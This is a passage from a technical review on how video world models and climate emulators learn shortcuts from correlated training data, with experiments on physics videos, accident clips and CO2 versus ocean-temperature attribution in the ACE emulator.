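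A change of architecture can remove most of the problem. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator for five tasks. A standard diffusion model trained on all five had an average position error of 0.086 inside the training range and 0.592 outside it. The paper's new model calculates velocity and acceleration from the three opening frames, learns only how the acceleration changes, and adds up the steps to get the next position. Its errors were 0.050 and 0.068, and it has 4.1 million parameters, compared with the diffusion model's 106 million. The opening frames and the training data were therefore sufficient for a model with the right structure. But that structure builds in part of the answer, because the model continues a constant motion correctly even without any learned correction. The model also draws each new frame by warping an old one, which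 makes it hard for a red square to turn into a ball.

### More combinations of familiar objects

Scaling worked much better when it added variety. Kang and colleagues used a second simulator, PHYRE, in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars, jars and grey balls, so there are 70 possible combinations. They set ten combinations aside for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. Even the smallest set included every pair of object types. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

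| Model parameters | Training combinations | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six training combinations included every pair of object types, and the model did well on familiar scenes, but two thirds of its videos of new combinations looked wrong. Most of the improvement came from adding the first 24 combinations. The later drop in wrong-looking videos from 18% to 10% is less certain, since it amounts to about eight of the 100 test videos.

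The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table cannot separate the effect of variety from that of volume. The experiments with missing speeds separate them better because every training set had 200,000 videos. Restoring part of the missing range improved the predictions without adding any data. The last row of the table shows that model size mattered too, but only this comparison, with 60 combinations, tests it. Larger models had not helped with speeds and sizes outside the training range.

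The model sometimes failed to combine events it had seen separately in training. In another experiment, half the training videos showed two balls colliding and half showed a ball bouncing off a wall. The model could combine these to predict a collision followed by a bounce. But when the red ball never appeared in the bouncing videos, it sometimes vanished after the collision. Most of the abnormal videos in the larger test also showed objects disappearing or changing shape.

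### A hanging lamp in an earthquake

A more recent experiment found that video models can learn some physical laws and apply them a little beyond their training data. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six pretrained video generators and trained small additions to them on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training loss was based only on matching the videos and contained no equation of motion. Each model received an opening frame and the ceiling's movement, then had to generate 12 seconds of the lamp swinging.

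They tested for three laws:

- **Resonance.** A lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency. All six models reproduced this, with a response at resonance within 6% of the correct value.
- **The arc.** The lamp hangs on a rigid rod, so it has to rise as it swings out. On a scale where 0 means that it stays on the correct circle and 1 means that it never rises, five models stayed below 0.5. The sixth, SANA, reached 0.64 for larger swings.
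- **Softening.** Wide swings take longer than narrow ones. The period is roughly proportional to 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians, and is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. After seeing two seconds of a real swing, five models reproduced between 60% and 132% of this lengthening (medians).

The softening result is the most surprising, because the nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. By the same reasoning as for the five failed grasps, the model might easily have failed to learn something that contributed so little to the loss.

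The team also checked whether the motion came from the shaking. They created counterfactual branches by halving, switching or stopping the shaking after six seconds. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately, and SANA followed 27.

Another test resembles the conflict between colour and shape. During training, the models also received the lamp's length as a number, which always agreed with the picture. When Li, Wang and colleagues supplied a wrong number, the models still took the swing's timing from the picture. Relying on the picture helped here, because the picture was right. The lamp's position led to errors, however, because the lamp was always in the middle of the training videos. When the support moved 750 mm to one side, four of the six models placed it too close to the centre, by a median of 75 to 288 mm.

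The clearest evidence that the models weren't copying the nearest training example comes from lamps of unfamiliar lengths. The training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 m, and the tests included 0.70 and 1.76 m. For each video, the team calculated the lamp length that would produce the swing shown. For Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, that length was always outside the training range on the correct side. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths differed from the test lengths by 14% to 17%.

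This limits Kang and colleagues' conclusion more than it contradicts it. Their claim that scaling alone does not produce general laws concerned models trained from scratch on a narrow set of videos, and such models also struggled with the lamps. Two models that Li, Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had about half of Wan's error on validation videos and learned the softening. But their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's did in all 36. When shown three lamps at once, they merged them into a single lamp in the middle of the frame, which is how every training video looked.

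Pretraining on varied videos is the most likely reason for the difference. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found information about physical plausibility inside large video models even when their output breaks physical laws. But pretraining isn't a complete explanation, since Stable Video Diffusion was also pretrained and failed on the moving balls. That model was older, and its test was harder, with speeds up to 50% above the training range.

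Wan was the only pretrained model that reproduced the softening when given a single frame of a lamp starting from rest at 45° or 60°, and it did so in three of four random seeds. Hunyuan and Helios left the lamp hanging motionless in all 40 releases from 60°. Both could make it swing when given two seconds of motion, so they had learned how a lamp swings but could not start the swing from an unfamiliar position.

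## Everyday videos with an unexpected outcome

Kang and colleagues made all their training videos of coloured balls themselves, so when a model made a mistake they could look up the most similar training example. Outsiders can't do this for large general-purpose video generators, because the developers don't release the training data. This makes it hard to tell whether a mistaken prediction was based on the details of the scene or only on what usually follows similar scenes. Accidents are a useful test because these two kinds of prediction differ. For example, a child running along a pavement usually keeps running, but will fall after tripping.

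### Accidents cut at the point of no return

In *Dreaming in Distribution* (2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps and marked the point of no return in each, when the mishap becomes unavoidable. Of these clips, 1,373 come from OOPS, a collection of people's accidents, and the other 114 show cooking mistakes from the cook's viewpoint. The OOPS clips run for a median of 1.5 seconds before the point of no return. When two annotators marked the same 100 clips, their marks differed by only 0.03 seconds on average.

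Four generators continued the clips from the cut. Two, Wan-VACE and Cosmos3-Super, have public weights, while Wan-2.7 and PixVerse are commercial services. For 510 of the clips, human reviewers compared the generated continuations with the real recordings. They judged separately whether the same event happened, whether the people, objects and scenery kept their appearance, and whether the motion was physically realistic.

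Each generator made one set of videos from a plain prompt and another from the same prompt with an alert added. A language model that can process video wrote the alert from the footage before the cut. The alert covered whether a failure was imminent, what would go wrong and what the consequence would be.

| Generator | Same event, plain prompt | Same event, with alert | Realistic motion, plain prompt | Realistic motion, with alert |
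|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% | 45.3% | 57.4% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% | 23.2% | 22.9% |

With the plain prompt, the generators reproduced the accident in at most 14% of the clips on which reviewers reached a verdict. The same videos passed 51% to 68% of the checks on appearance, so a score for visual quality would hide most of these failures. The alert nearly tripled Wan-VACE's rate of correct events but cut its rate of realistic motion by almost two thirds, which shows that accuracy and realism can move in opposite directions.

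The jump for Wan-2.7 is the most informative result. The language model wrote its alert using only the footage before the cut, which suggests that this footage was often enough to foresee the accident. Wan-2.7 could also draw the accident once the prompt described it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval around 62.2% runs from 46.3% to 77.8%, which is about as wide as expected with 40 clips. Peddi and colleagues think Wan-2.7 may have gained more than the others because it redraws the whole clip instead of only adding frames to the end.

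Every clip in the dataset ends in a mishap, however, so the test never penalises a generator for predicting a mishap where none happens. A generator that made everyone fall over might score well even if it used little detail from the scene.

More detailed prompts added little. Peddi and colleagues tried five kinds of guidance on the full dataset with the two open models, including step-by-step forecasts of who would do what. The share of matching events rose from 4.7% to at most 7.5% for Wan-VACE, and from 3.0% to at most 7.7% for Cosmos3-Super. But these scores come from an automated judge that is a poor substitute for the reviewers. Its verdicts on the event matched theirs 76.7% of the time, while a judge that always answered "different outcome" would have matched them 78.3% of the time. It also gave Wan-2.7 with the alert a score of 13.2%, while the reviewers gave it 62.2%.

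They also tried steering the open models during generation by smoothing the motion and keeping people and backgrounds consistent over time. Any effect was too small to distinguish from noise in the measuring tools.

Peddi and colleagues conclude that pretraining biases the generators towards calm, routine motion. This is plausible, since robot world models have a similar "optimism bias" towards predicting success, but the experiment cannot confirm it. They say they use "out-of-distribution" to mean a departure from routine and make no claim about the contents of the training data. Other causes are also possible. For example, Cosmos3-Super receives only the last five frames before the cut, about 0.21 seconds, which may be too little to show that someone has lost their balance.

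### Videos played backwards

A generated video is only one sample of what is likely under a model. In *YoCausal* (2026), Xie, Li and colleagues tested models on real clips instead. They reversed copies of 1,232 clips of everyday events, physics demonstrations, people and animals. They added the same random noise to both versions of each clip and measured how accurately a model could remove it, averaging over ten noise levels. Diffusion models tend to remove noise more accurately from videos that are more likely given what they have learned. The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the share of clips for which the error is larger on the reversed copy. A model with no information about the direction of time should score about 50%.

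The 13 open models averaged between 41% and 59%, while people who watched both versions and picked out the reversed one scored 79%. HunyuanVideo scored 86.5% on human actions but only 25.8% on the 500 clips of everyday events, which is far too low to be chance. Most of these clips were easier for it to denoise in reverse, and knowledge of causes is unlikely to be the reason. Xie and colleagues suggest that models with low scores have learned how smoothly images change but not which way time runs.

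Their second measure tries to separate causes from the direction of time. A reversed clip of a moving car looks odd, but a reversed clip of a hammer breaking a vase also puts the effect before the cause. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro sorted the clips by whether one event visibly caused another. Xie and colleagues then subtracted the RSI for the non-causal clips from the RSI for the causal ones. The largest difference for any model was 5.9 percentage points, from the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, compared with 8.7 for people. LTX-Video-2B, which had the highest RSI of any model, scored −0.2. The standard error of the difference would be nearly 3 points even if the clips split evenly between the two groups, so the best models are only about two standard errors above zero.

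The design rules out some kinds of familiarity. Both versions of a clip contain the same objects, colours and lighting, so a model cannot distinguish them by which things appear together. When Xie and colleagues removed the captions for three models, the RSI changed by a modest 2.4 points at most, but the causal difference changed by up to 2.7, which is large on that scale.

The design can't rule out that a model is relying on familiarity with the usual order of events. Videos of vases breaking are common and videos of vases reassembling are rare, so a model that had only memorised the order would also have a larger error on the reversed clip. Subtracting the non-causal clips doesn't solve this if causal events also follow a more regular order. Most of the original clips show ordinary outcomes, so the usual outcome and the correct one rarely differ, unlike in the accident clips. The test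 also fails for events that look the same forwards and backwards, such as a swinging Newton's cradle, and it requires access to a model's weights.

### Physical information inside the generator

A model might contain the right information and still generate the wrong video. Esmati and colleagues looked for such information in small versions of the video generators Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They started from finished videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and ran the generators' noise-removing steps approximately in reverse. At each step they recorded the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

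They then trained linear probes on 60% of the videos. A linear probe classifies a video by whether a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold. On the remaining videos, probes trained on Wan's activations were right 81% of the time on average. Probes trained on the compressed video that Wan receives as input were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, so the model's layers must have made the information readable by a linear probe. Other probes recovered the starting position and speed of a thrown ball in videos from Kang and colleagues' simulator.

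This is good evidence that the models represent more than surface appearance. But a probe learns from labels that the generator never had, and it can use any pattern that matches them, whether or not the generator uses it. For example, a network might encode a ball's speed to draw the right amount of motion blur, but not use it to place the ball in later frames.

Finding out what the generator uses requires changing something inside it and observing the result. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the models generated videos. In Wan, plausibility suffered most when the noise was added to early layers, with the largest effect around layers 3 to 5, whereas the probes were most accurate at layer 22 of 30. The layers where physical information is easiest to read are therefore not the ones that affect the output most.

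Even this experiment doesn't settle whether the signal guides generation, because noise disrupts all the information in a layer. The plausibility scores also came from the same kind of probe. A more precise test would shift the activations only along the direction the probe uses, then check the resulting video without using a probe.

The probes and the reversal test also use complete videos, in which the impossible event has already happened. Recognising a violation is a different task from predicting an accident, so a model could succeed at the first and still fail on the clips that stop at the point of no return.

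### Four explanations for a wrong continuation

Suppose a generator keeps the stumbling child on her feet. It may have learned a shortcut, because running children in its training data mostly kept running. But the data might instead contain too few falls for the model to learn what one looks like. The clip might be ambiguous, or the model might give a fall a reasonable probability and happen to sample something else. Different tests help to separate these explanations:

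| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous clip | Show the same frames to people or another model | They disagree about what happens next |
| Sampling preference | Generate many videos with different random seeds | The correct outcome appears with some seeds |
| Missing data | Describe the outcome in the prompt | The model still cannot generate it |
| Co-occurrence | Train on more routine examples and the same number of rare ones | Errors on the rare ones increase |

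In *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) checked whether videos of dropped objects were ambiguous. They showed 15 people the last frame before the cut and a description of what had just happened. The recorded outcome received the most support overall, though people also gave other reasonable answers.

Familiarity does not easily explain how the generators failed. Google's Veo 3.1 and Runway Gen-4.5 made the object drop in 96% of the clips that were cut at the moment of release, but the median delays were 0.9 and 1.7 seconds. Cosmos-Predict-2.5 never made it drop. Since released objects nearly always fall, this looks more like a tendency to keep the scene still than a prediction of the usual outcome.

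For *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 300 pairs of nearly identical starting images with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and the same box just past that point. A model passes a pair only if it gets both outcomes right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The best of 11 video models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. The models did worse than guessing mainly because they tended to generate the same outcome for both images.

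Ambiguity doesn't explain this, because Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words, solved 87.3% of the pairs of real-world scenes, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. Stating the outcome in the prompt raised the best model's average to 73.7%, so an inability to draw the outcome explains only part of it. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated chain reactions. Describing the whole chain helped nine models produce the right events, but the motion they generated remained inaccurate.

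Luo and colleagues also included a control that the accident clips lack. They moved objects in equal steps, only some of which crossed the tipping point. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in words, changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed it and 15% of those that did not. The video models changed their predictions about equally often in both cases, so they were not responding to whether the object had crossed the tipping point.

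With only one video per image, this test provides little information about sampling. If both videos in a pair start from the same noise, they might show the same outcome for that reason alone. Khanbayov and Kurban avoided this problem by testing every requested physical value with every seed and calculating how much of the variation in the results came from the seed. The seed accounted for 92% of the variation for CogVideoX's thrown ball, and it clearly determined the result in five of the eight combinations of model and task that they could analyse. Averaging over seeds would have hidden this effect. Applying the same design to the accident clips would show whether the child falls with some seeds or with none.

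Separating co-occurrence from missing data requires control over the training set. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled training set of collisions between objects that always look the same but differ in bounciness and relative mass. A demonstration video reveals the current rule, and the model then predicts a collision from a different starting position. Rare rules always make up 5% of the training samples, while the common rule appears 1, 4 or 16 times as often. If errors on rare rules grow with this ratio, a shortage of rare examples cannot be the reason, because their expected number stays the same.

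Xiao and colleagues compare each prediction with two simulations from the same starting position, one following the demonstrated rule and the other the common rule. In one published example, the prediction from an existing model, MaNGO, moved closer to the common rule after the collision, even though the demonstration showed a rare rule.

Favouring the common rule isn't always a mistake. When a demonstration is too short to identify the rule, the more frequent one is the better guess. It becomes a shortcut when frequency outweighs evidence that should settle the matter. Xiao and colleagues' own method, RIFT, makes this trade-off explicit by choosing the rule e with the lowest value of

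E(e) − τ log n(e)

E(e) measures how poorly the rule explains the demonstration, n(e) is how often the rule occurred in training, and τ sets how much frequency counts. If τ = 1 and one rule occurred 16 times as often as another, the rarer rule is chosen only if its E(e) is lower by more than log 16, or about 2.8. With τ = 0, frequency has no direct influence on the choice. In two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.09 metres, about half that of the next best method.

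Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial video generator on a different mix of videos. They could fine-tune copies of an open one, giving each copy the same accident videos but a different number of routine clips. That would measure how strongly a known imbalance affects the model, but it would not show which imbalance, if any, caused its original mistakes.

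## Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide in climate emulators

Climate modellers can often generate their own training data, unlike outsiders studying a commercial video generator. They train emulators, a kind of learned simulator, on the output of physics-based programs, so they can change one input to the program and see what the emulator should have predicted. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) in Seattle used this method to expose a shortcut in their own model, the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), and design training data that corrected it.

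### Two inputs that rose together

ACE predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current temperature, humidity and winds in eight layers of air, on a grid with cells about 100 km wide. It also receives conditions that the user sets for the whole rollout, mainly sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and the global concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2). These conditions play the same role as the actions in a driving or robot model. ACE simulates about 1,500 years per day, roughly 130 times as fast as a physics-based model of similar resolution.

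*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2025) trained the second version of the emulator on two datasets covering the period since 1940. One was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. The other was output from SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model developed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, run with observed ocean temperatures and CO2.

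Both the ocean's temperature and the CO2 concentration rose over this period. CO2 traps heat, which the ocean absorbs over decades, but ACE learns from changes over six hours. Its training data therefore provide little evidence of which input warmed the atmosphere. ACE receives both inputs, unlike the model in the hidden-animal example, but it can still confuse their effects.

A simplified calculation shows how. Let S be the ocean's warming and C a measure of CO2, scaled so that both rise from 0 to 1 over the record. Suppose the air near the surface simply warms by S. A model that predicts

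wS + (1 − w)C

then fits the record perfectly for any weight w, because S and C are always equal. If a user holds CO2 at its starting level, however, the model predicts only a fraction w of the true warming.

The ocean controls most of the warming near the surface once its temperature is set. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that air over the sea exchanges heat with the water, and winds then carry warmer, moister air over land. Physics-based models that are given the historical ocean warming reproduce the global warming trend even with CO2 at its pre-industrial level. The direct effect of CO2 is clearest in the stratosphere, which cools as the concentration rises.

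ACE2 scored very well on historical data. For yearly global temperature near the surface, the version trained on ERA5 had an R² of 0.93 over 81 years, compared with 0.97 between two runs of SHiELD that differed only in their starting weather. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls good performance on historical climate a necessary but insufficient test, and ACE2 is an example of why it is insufficient.

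### Changing one input at a time

Watt-Meyer and colleagues held CO2 at its 1940 level of 307 parts per million while the ocean warmed as it really had. The emulator lost much of its warming near the surface, mainly over land at high latitudes. They had no matching SHiELD run for comparison, so Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, produced one with CO2 held at its 1979 level. SHiELD's surface air kept warming along with the ocean, but ACE2-SHiELD, the version of the emulator trained on SHiELD's historical runs, warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. ACE2-SHiELD correctly kept the stratosphere near its 1979 temperature, so it had learned a real effect of CO2 there as well as the false one near the surface.

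The second test warms the ocean by 4 K everywhere and keeps CO2 at its historical values. In physics-based models, the land then warms more than the ocean. In ACE2-SHiELD, the air over the ocean warmed only slightly and the land cooled.

The simple weighted average above cannot explain this result, because it would underestimate the warming but never turn it into cooling. An ocean 4 K warmer was also well outside the range of the training data, so the ocean temperatures were new to the emulator, as was their combination with the carbon dioxide level.

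*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) tested a milder warming of 2 K, with CO2 held at about 370 parts per million. It compared three learned models with AM4, a physics-based model. AM4 warmed the land more than the ocean, as expected from how dry surfaces affect the change of temperature with height. ACE2-ERA5, the version trained on ERA5, warmed some land areas and cooled others. Nvidia's cBottle underestimated the warming over land. NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with a conventional calculation of air flow, reproduced the stronger warming over land.

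The differences between models suggest that correlated inputs are only part of the problem. Clark and colleagues also note that a version of ACE trained without CO2 responded less realistically to warmer oceans than two other emulators trained in the same way. Training without CO2 prevents a model from attributing the ocean's effect to CO2, so the model's architecture probably matters too.

Rainfall predictions were more accurate. All three models in the 2 K test produced roughly the expected increase of 3% per degree. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from ordinary weather, because warm air can hold more water vapour and heavy tropical rain begins when there is enough vapour overhead. These quantities vary from day to day, so the historical record contains many examples of the relationship, though it contains no example of the whole ocean warming by 2 K at once.

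The third test requires an ocean whose temperature can change. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) connected the emulator to a slab ocean, a simple physics model that treats the upper ocean as one well-mixed layer of water. The layer warms or cools according to the heat it exchanges with the air, plus a fixed allowance for heat carried by ocean currents. They trained this version on SHiELD simulations in equilibrium with one, two or four times the 1997 concentration of CO2. It then reproduced the equilibrium climate at three times that concentration, which was not in its training data.

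After CO2 was suddenly quadrupled, SHiELD's stratosphere cooled over about two months, while its lower atmosphere warmed gradually along with the ocean. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere moved almost immediately towards the final climate, reaching it in less than 15 days in the stratosphere and about 90 days lower down. Its slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but only because errors in the heat flowing into and out of it largely cancelled.

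In the training data, quadrupled CO2 always appeared with an atmosphere that had already fully warmed. The emulator could therefore use CO2 to identify the climate without learning how long the atmosphere takes to warm. Its predictions also violated conservation of energy, because the air became hotter and moister without enough energy entering from space or the surface.

A more direct test held the entire atmosphere fixed and changed only the CO2 value given to the emulator. This should meaningfully affect only two of the six radiation flows that ACE2-SOM predicts. Less infrared radiation should escape to space, and more should reach the ground. The emulator got both changes roughly right, but it also changed the sunlight at the surface and the infrared radiation leaving the ground, which depends on the ground's temperature.

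The same error appeared after the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, when the infrared radiation leaving the ocean was 5 to 10 watts per square metre too high. At 294 K, each degree of warming increases this radiation by about 5.8 watts per square metre, so an error that large would require the ocean to be 0.9 to 1.7 K too warm, but it was never that far off.

Training on a different simulation, in which CO2 rose by 2% a year for 70 years, did not fix either problem. That run included many more CO2 concentrations than the three equilibrium climates, but the ocean still warmed as CO2 rose, so the two inputs remained correlated and having more values of each helped little.

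### Simulations with random CO2

SHiELD can simulate combinations that have never occurred, so Clark and colleagues designed a set of runs to supply them. They made nine five-year simulations, all with the same ocean temperatures. These followed the average seasonal cycle, plus a uniform warming that grew by 1 K per year. Meanwhile, CO2 changed every 30 days according to

X = 2ⁿ X₀

where n is a random number drawn evenly from the range −2 to 2, and X₀ is a central concentration. Three runs used the 1997 level of 363 parts per million as X₀, three used twice that level and three used four times. Across all nine, CO2 could therefore fall to about 90 parts per million or reach 5,800.

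The exponent makes a halving of CO2 as likely as a doubling. This is appropriate because CO2's effect on radiation is roughly proportional to the logarithm of its concentration. The 30-day interval gives the stratosphere time to adjust, which takes on the order of a week.

This breaks the correlation because the date alone determines how much the ocean has warmed, and n does not depend on the date. Each central value also appears with the full range of ocean temperatures. The probability of a given CO2 level is therefore the same when the ocean is 1 K warmer as when it is 4 K warmer:

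p(X | S) = p(X)

Some correlation between the ocean's warming and the logarithm of CO2 remains by chance. The team trained on six runs of about 61 draws each, which would typically leave a correlation of about 0.04, positive or negative.

In the simplified calculation, the model's error is (1 − w)(C − S). C and S were equal throughout the historical record, so the error was zero for any w, and training did not favor one weight over another. In the new runs, C and S differ almost all the time, and only w = 1 removes the error. Because CO2 changes suddenly, the new runs also include states in which the atmosphere has not yet adjusted, which were absent from the equilibrium simulations.

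### What the new runs added

To measure the effect of the random-CO2 runs, Clark and colleagues trained emulators on two data sets, each covering 90 simulated years. One had 45 years of historical simulations and 45 of equilibrium climates. The other had 30 years of each and 30 years with random CO2. For each data set, they trained models with and without an energy constraint, each from two random starting points, making eight models in all. The version with both random CO2 and the energy constraint is called ACE2S-SHiELD+.

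Keeping the totals equal matters because any improvement might otherwise have come from more data. The earlier emulators used more data, about 132 years for ACE2-SHiELD and 120 for ACE2-SOM.

| Test | SHiELD (physics model) | Earlier emulator | New emulator, no random CO2 | New emulator, with random CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 fixed at 1979 level | Surface air warms with the ocean, stratosphere stays steady | Surface air warms only about 0.3 K | Surface air reasonable, stratosphere too cold | Both accurate |
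| Ocean 4 K warmer | Land and ocean both warm | Land cools | Some improvement | Accurate, with an error of 0.22 K |
| CO2 suddenly quadrupled | Stratosphere cools over about 60 days, lower air warms slowly | Atmosphere jumps to its final climate | Slower, but still too fast | Close match |

In the fixed-CO2 test, the new emulator did reasonably well near the surface without any random-CO2 data. Combining historical and equilibrium simulations probably helped, because the relationship between CO2 and ocean temperature differs between them. But the emulator also had a larger network, a different training loss and random variation in its forecasts, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

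The random-CO2 runs were decisive in the harder tests. With the ocean 4 K warmer, ACE2S-SHiELD+ predicted the pattern of warming with a global root-mean-square error of only 0.22 K. After a sudden quadrupling of CO2, it matched SHiELD's temperatures at every height and reproduced the geographic pattern of the response. In SHiELD, evaporation over the oceans decreased in the first week, whereas ACE2-SOM and the new emulator without random CO2 predicted an increase over most ocean areas. Ten years after the quadrupling, the emulator without random CO2 had still not settled into the correct climate.

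Besides removing a correlation, these runs exposed the emulator to as much as 16 times the 1997 level of CO2, while the other training set stopped at four times. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the comparison model's remaining stratospheric error to this narrower range. But range cannot be the whole explanation, because that model's stratosphere also changed too abruptly at concentrations within its training range. The equilibrium data also included warm oceans, though only alongside raised CO2.

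The energy constraint was meant to correct the missing energy directly. After each six-hour step, the emulator adds up the energy entering the atmosphere from space and the surface, plus a small constant for an imbalance in SHiELD itself. It compares this total with the change in the atmosphere's energy, then adds the same temperature correction everywhere to make the two agree.

Without random-CO2 data, the constraint slowed the jump after CO2 was quadrupled but did not reproduce SHiELD's timing. The constraint relies on energy flows predicted by the emulator, so if those are wrong, the energy budget can balance at the wrong temperature. A uniform correction also cannot fix errors that differ between land and sea or vary with height. With random-CO2 data, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint.

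### Other forcings and a regime shift

ACE2S-SHiELD+ can separate the effects of CO2 and ocean temperature, but it has no inputs for methane, nitrous oxide or aerosols, the small particles that affect sunlight and clouds. These can all vary independently of CO2 in future emissions scenarios. A single random number per month would not represent aerosols, because they stay in the air for less time than these gases and their concentrations differ greatly from place to place. In runs with the slab ocean, sea ice also follows a fixed seasonal cycle, which weakens the emulator's response to CO2.

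A separate problem appeared when the team ran the emulator for 1,000 years in each of four equilibrium climates. Three of the runs were stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated and its water content fell almost to zero within a year. The air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years, with no change in the inputs to cause it. Tests without the random-CO2 data or the energy constraint suggest that neither was the main cause.

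The method also requires a physics-based program that can generate the missing combinations, and the emulator inherits that program's errors. Nobody can rerun the actual climate of the past 80 years with random CO2 levels, so an emulator trained only on ERA5 needs a different remedy.

### Hiding or removing the CO2 input

One option is to leave CO2 out of the emulator's inputs, as *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a systematic comparison of AI weather and climate models, did for its simulations of 1979 to 2024. Yermakov and colleagues explain that average CO2 rises every year, so an emulator can use it to infer the year. Without CO2, a model has to reproduce the warming trend from the ocean temperature and sea ice.

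ACE also had this problem. A version that Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained without CO2 somewhat underestimated both the warming near the surface and the cooling of the stratosphere. The trend in ocean temperature is small compared with its seasonal and yearly changes, so a model can easily miss it. Yermakov and colleagues tried to make ACE rely less on any single input by randomly hiding up to 20 of its 44 inputs at each training step. For 2015 to 2024, a period outside the training data, this reduced the error in the warming trend from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade. The emulator still warmed too slowly, and a model with no CO2 input cannot be used to answer questions about the effect of CO2 alone.

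### Adding the radiation from physics

In February 2026, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues argued in *Examining Fast Radiative Feedbacks Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* that some responses to CO2 are already present in data from today's climate. When CO2 rises suddenly, the lower atmosphere loses heat more slowly. Less water vapour then condenses to balance the loss, so rainfall decreases within about ten days. In eight physics-based models, the ocean surface warmed by only about 0.1 °C in the month after CO2 quadrupled. An emulator that has learned how ordinary weather responds to heating should therefore be able to predict this early drop in rainfall, even if its training data included no CO2 concentrations that high.

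To test this, they used a version of ACE with no CO2 input, trained on 40 years of simulations with CO2 held at its 2010 level. At every step, a physics-based radiation program calculated how much the air would heat at the new and old CO2 concentrations, and they added the difference to ACE's temperatures. Quadrupling CO2 warms the lower atmosphere by only about 0.1 K per day, much less than ordinary weather does.

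The standard ACE still responded incorrectly. Its architecture mixes information from the whole globe when it predicts rainfall, and the added heating was nearly uniform, but weather never heats the whole planet evenly. When the team restricted the rainfall prediction to a column of air and its immediate neighbours, and made related changes elsewhere in the network, the global changes in rainfall and evaporation agreed well with the physics model. The team tested carbon dioxide concentrations from half to eight times the 2010 level, averaging 96 one-month simulations for each. The training data had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information, which the standard network did not use correctly.

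This supports the argument only for fast responses. The simulations lasted a month, and their ocean temperatures did not respond to CO2. Clark and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the approach works in long simulations with a responsive ocean, and that it leaves out rapid changes in clouds. The approach is also slow, because the radiation program takes about 8 seconds for each of its two calculations per step, while ACE takes 0.35 seconds.

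Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, also add the direct effect of CO2 from physics, but apply the idea to an emulator that already has a CO2 input. Their method, ReRoute, always gives the learned network the same reference concentration s₀. The actual concentration s enters only through a known radiation calculation Γ, so the prediction is

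G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

where G is the network, x is the state of the atmosphere and z is everything else, including the ocean temperature. They then train G a little further on its original data. Since the network no longer sees CO2 change, it has to learn the remaining changes from the other inputs.

Yao and colleagues started from Clark and colleagues' new emulator, trained without random-CO2 data. Their method reduced its overall error by 18.2% after a sudden quadrupling of CO2 and by 31.8% when CO2 varied randomly. In the milder fixed-CO2 test, the error rose slightly, from 0.0311 to 0.0330, consistent with the earlier finding that this emulator already handled that case fairly well. The gains depend on knowing how CO2 first affects the atmosphere, which is understood unusually well and may be much harder to determine for other inputs.

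Yao and colleagues also applied ReRoute to ACE2-ERA5. With this change, holding CO2 at its 1940 level removed much less of the historical warming, as it should. But the design makes this result likely, because CO2 can no longer influence the surface through the network's direct input. There is also no record of a world with 1940 CO2 and today's oceans to check the size of the remaining change against.

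## Rare combinations of action and scene in Minecraft

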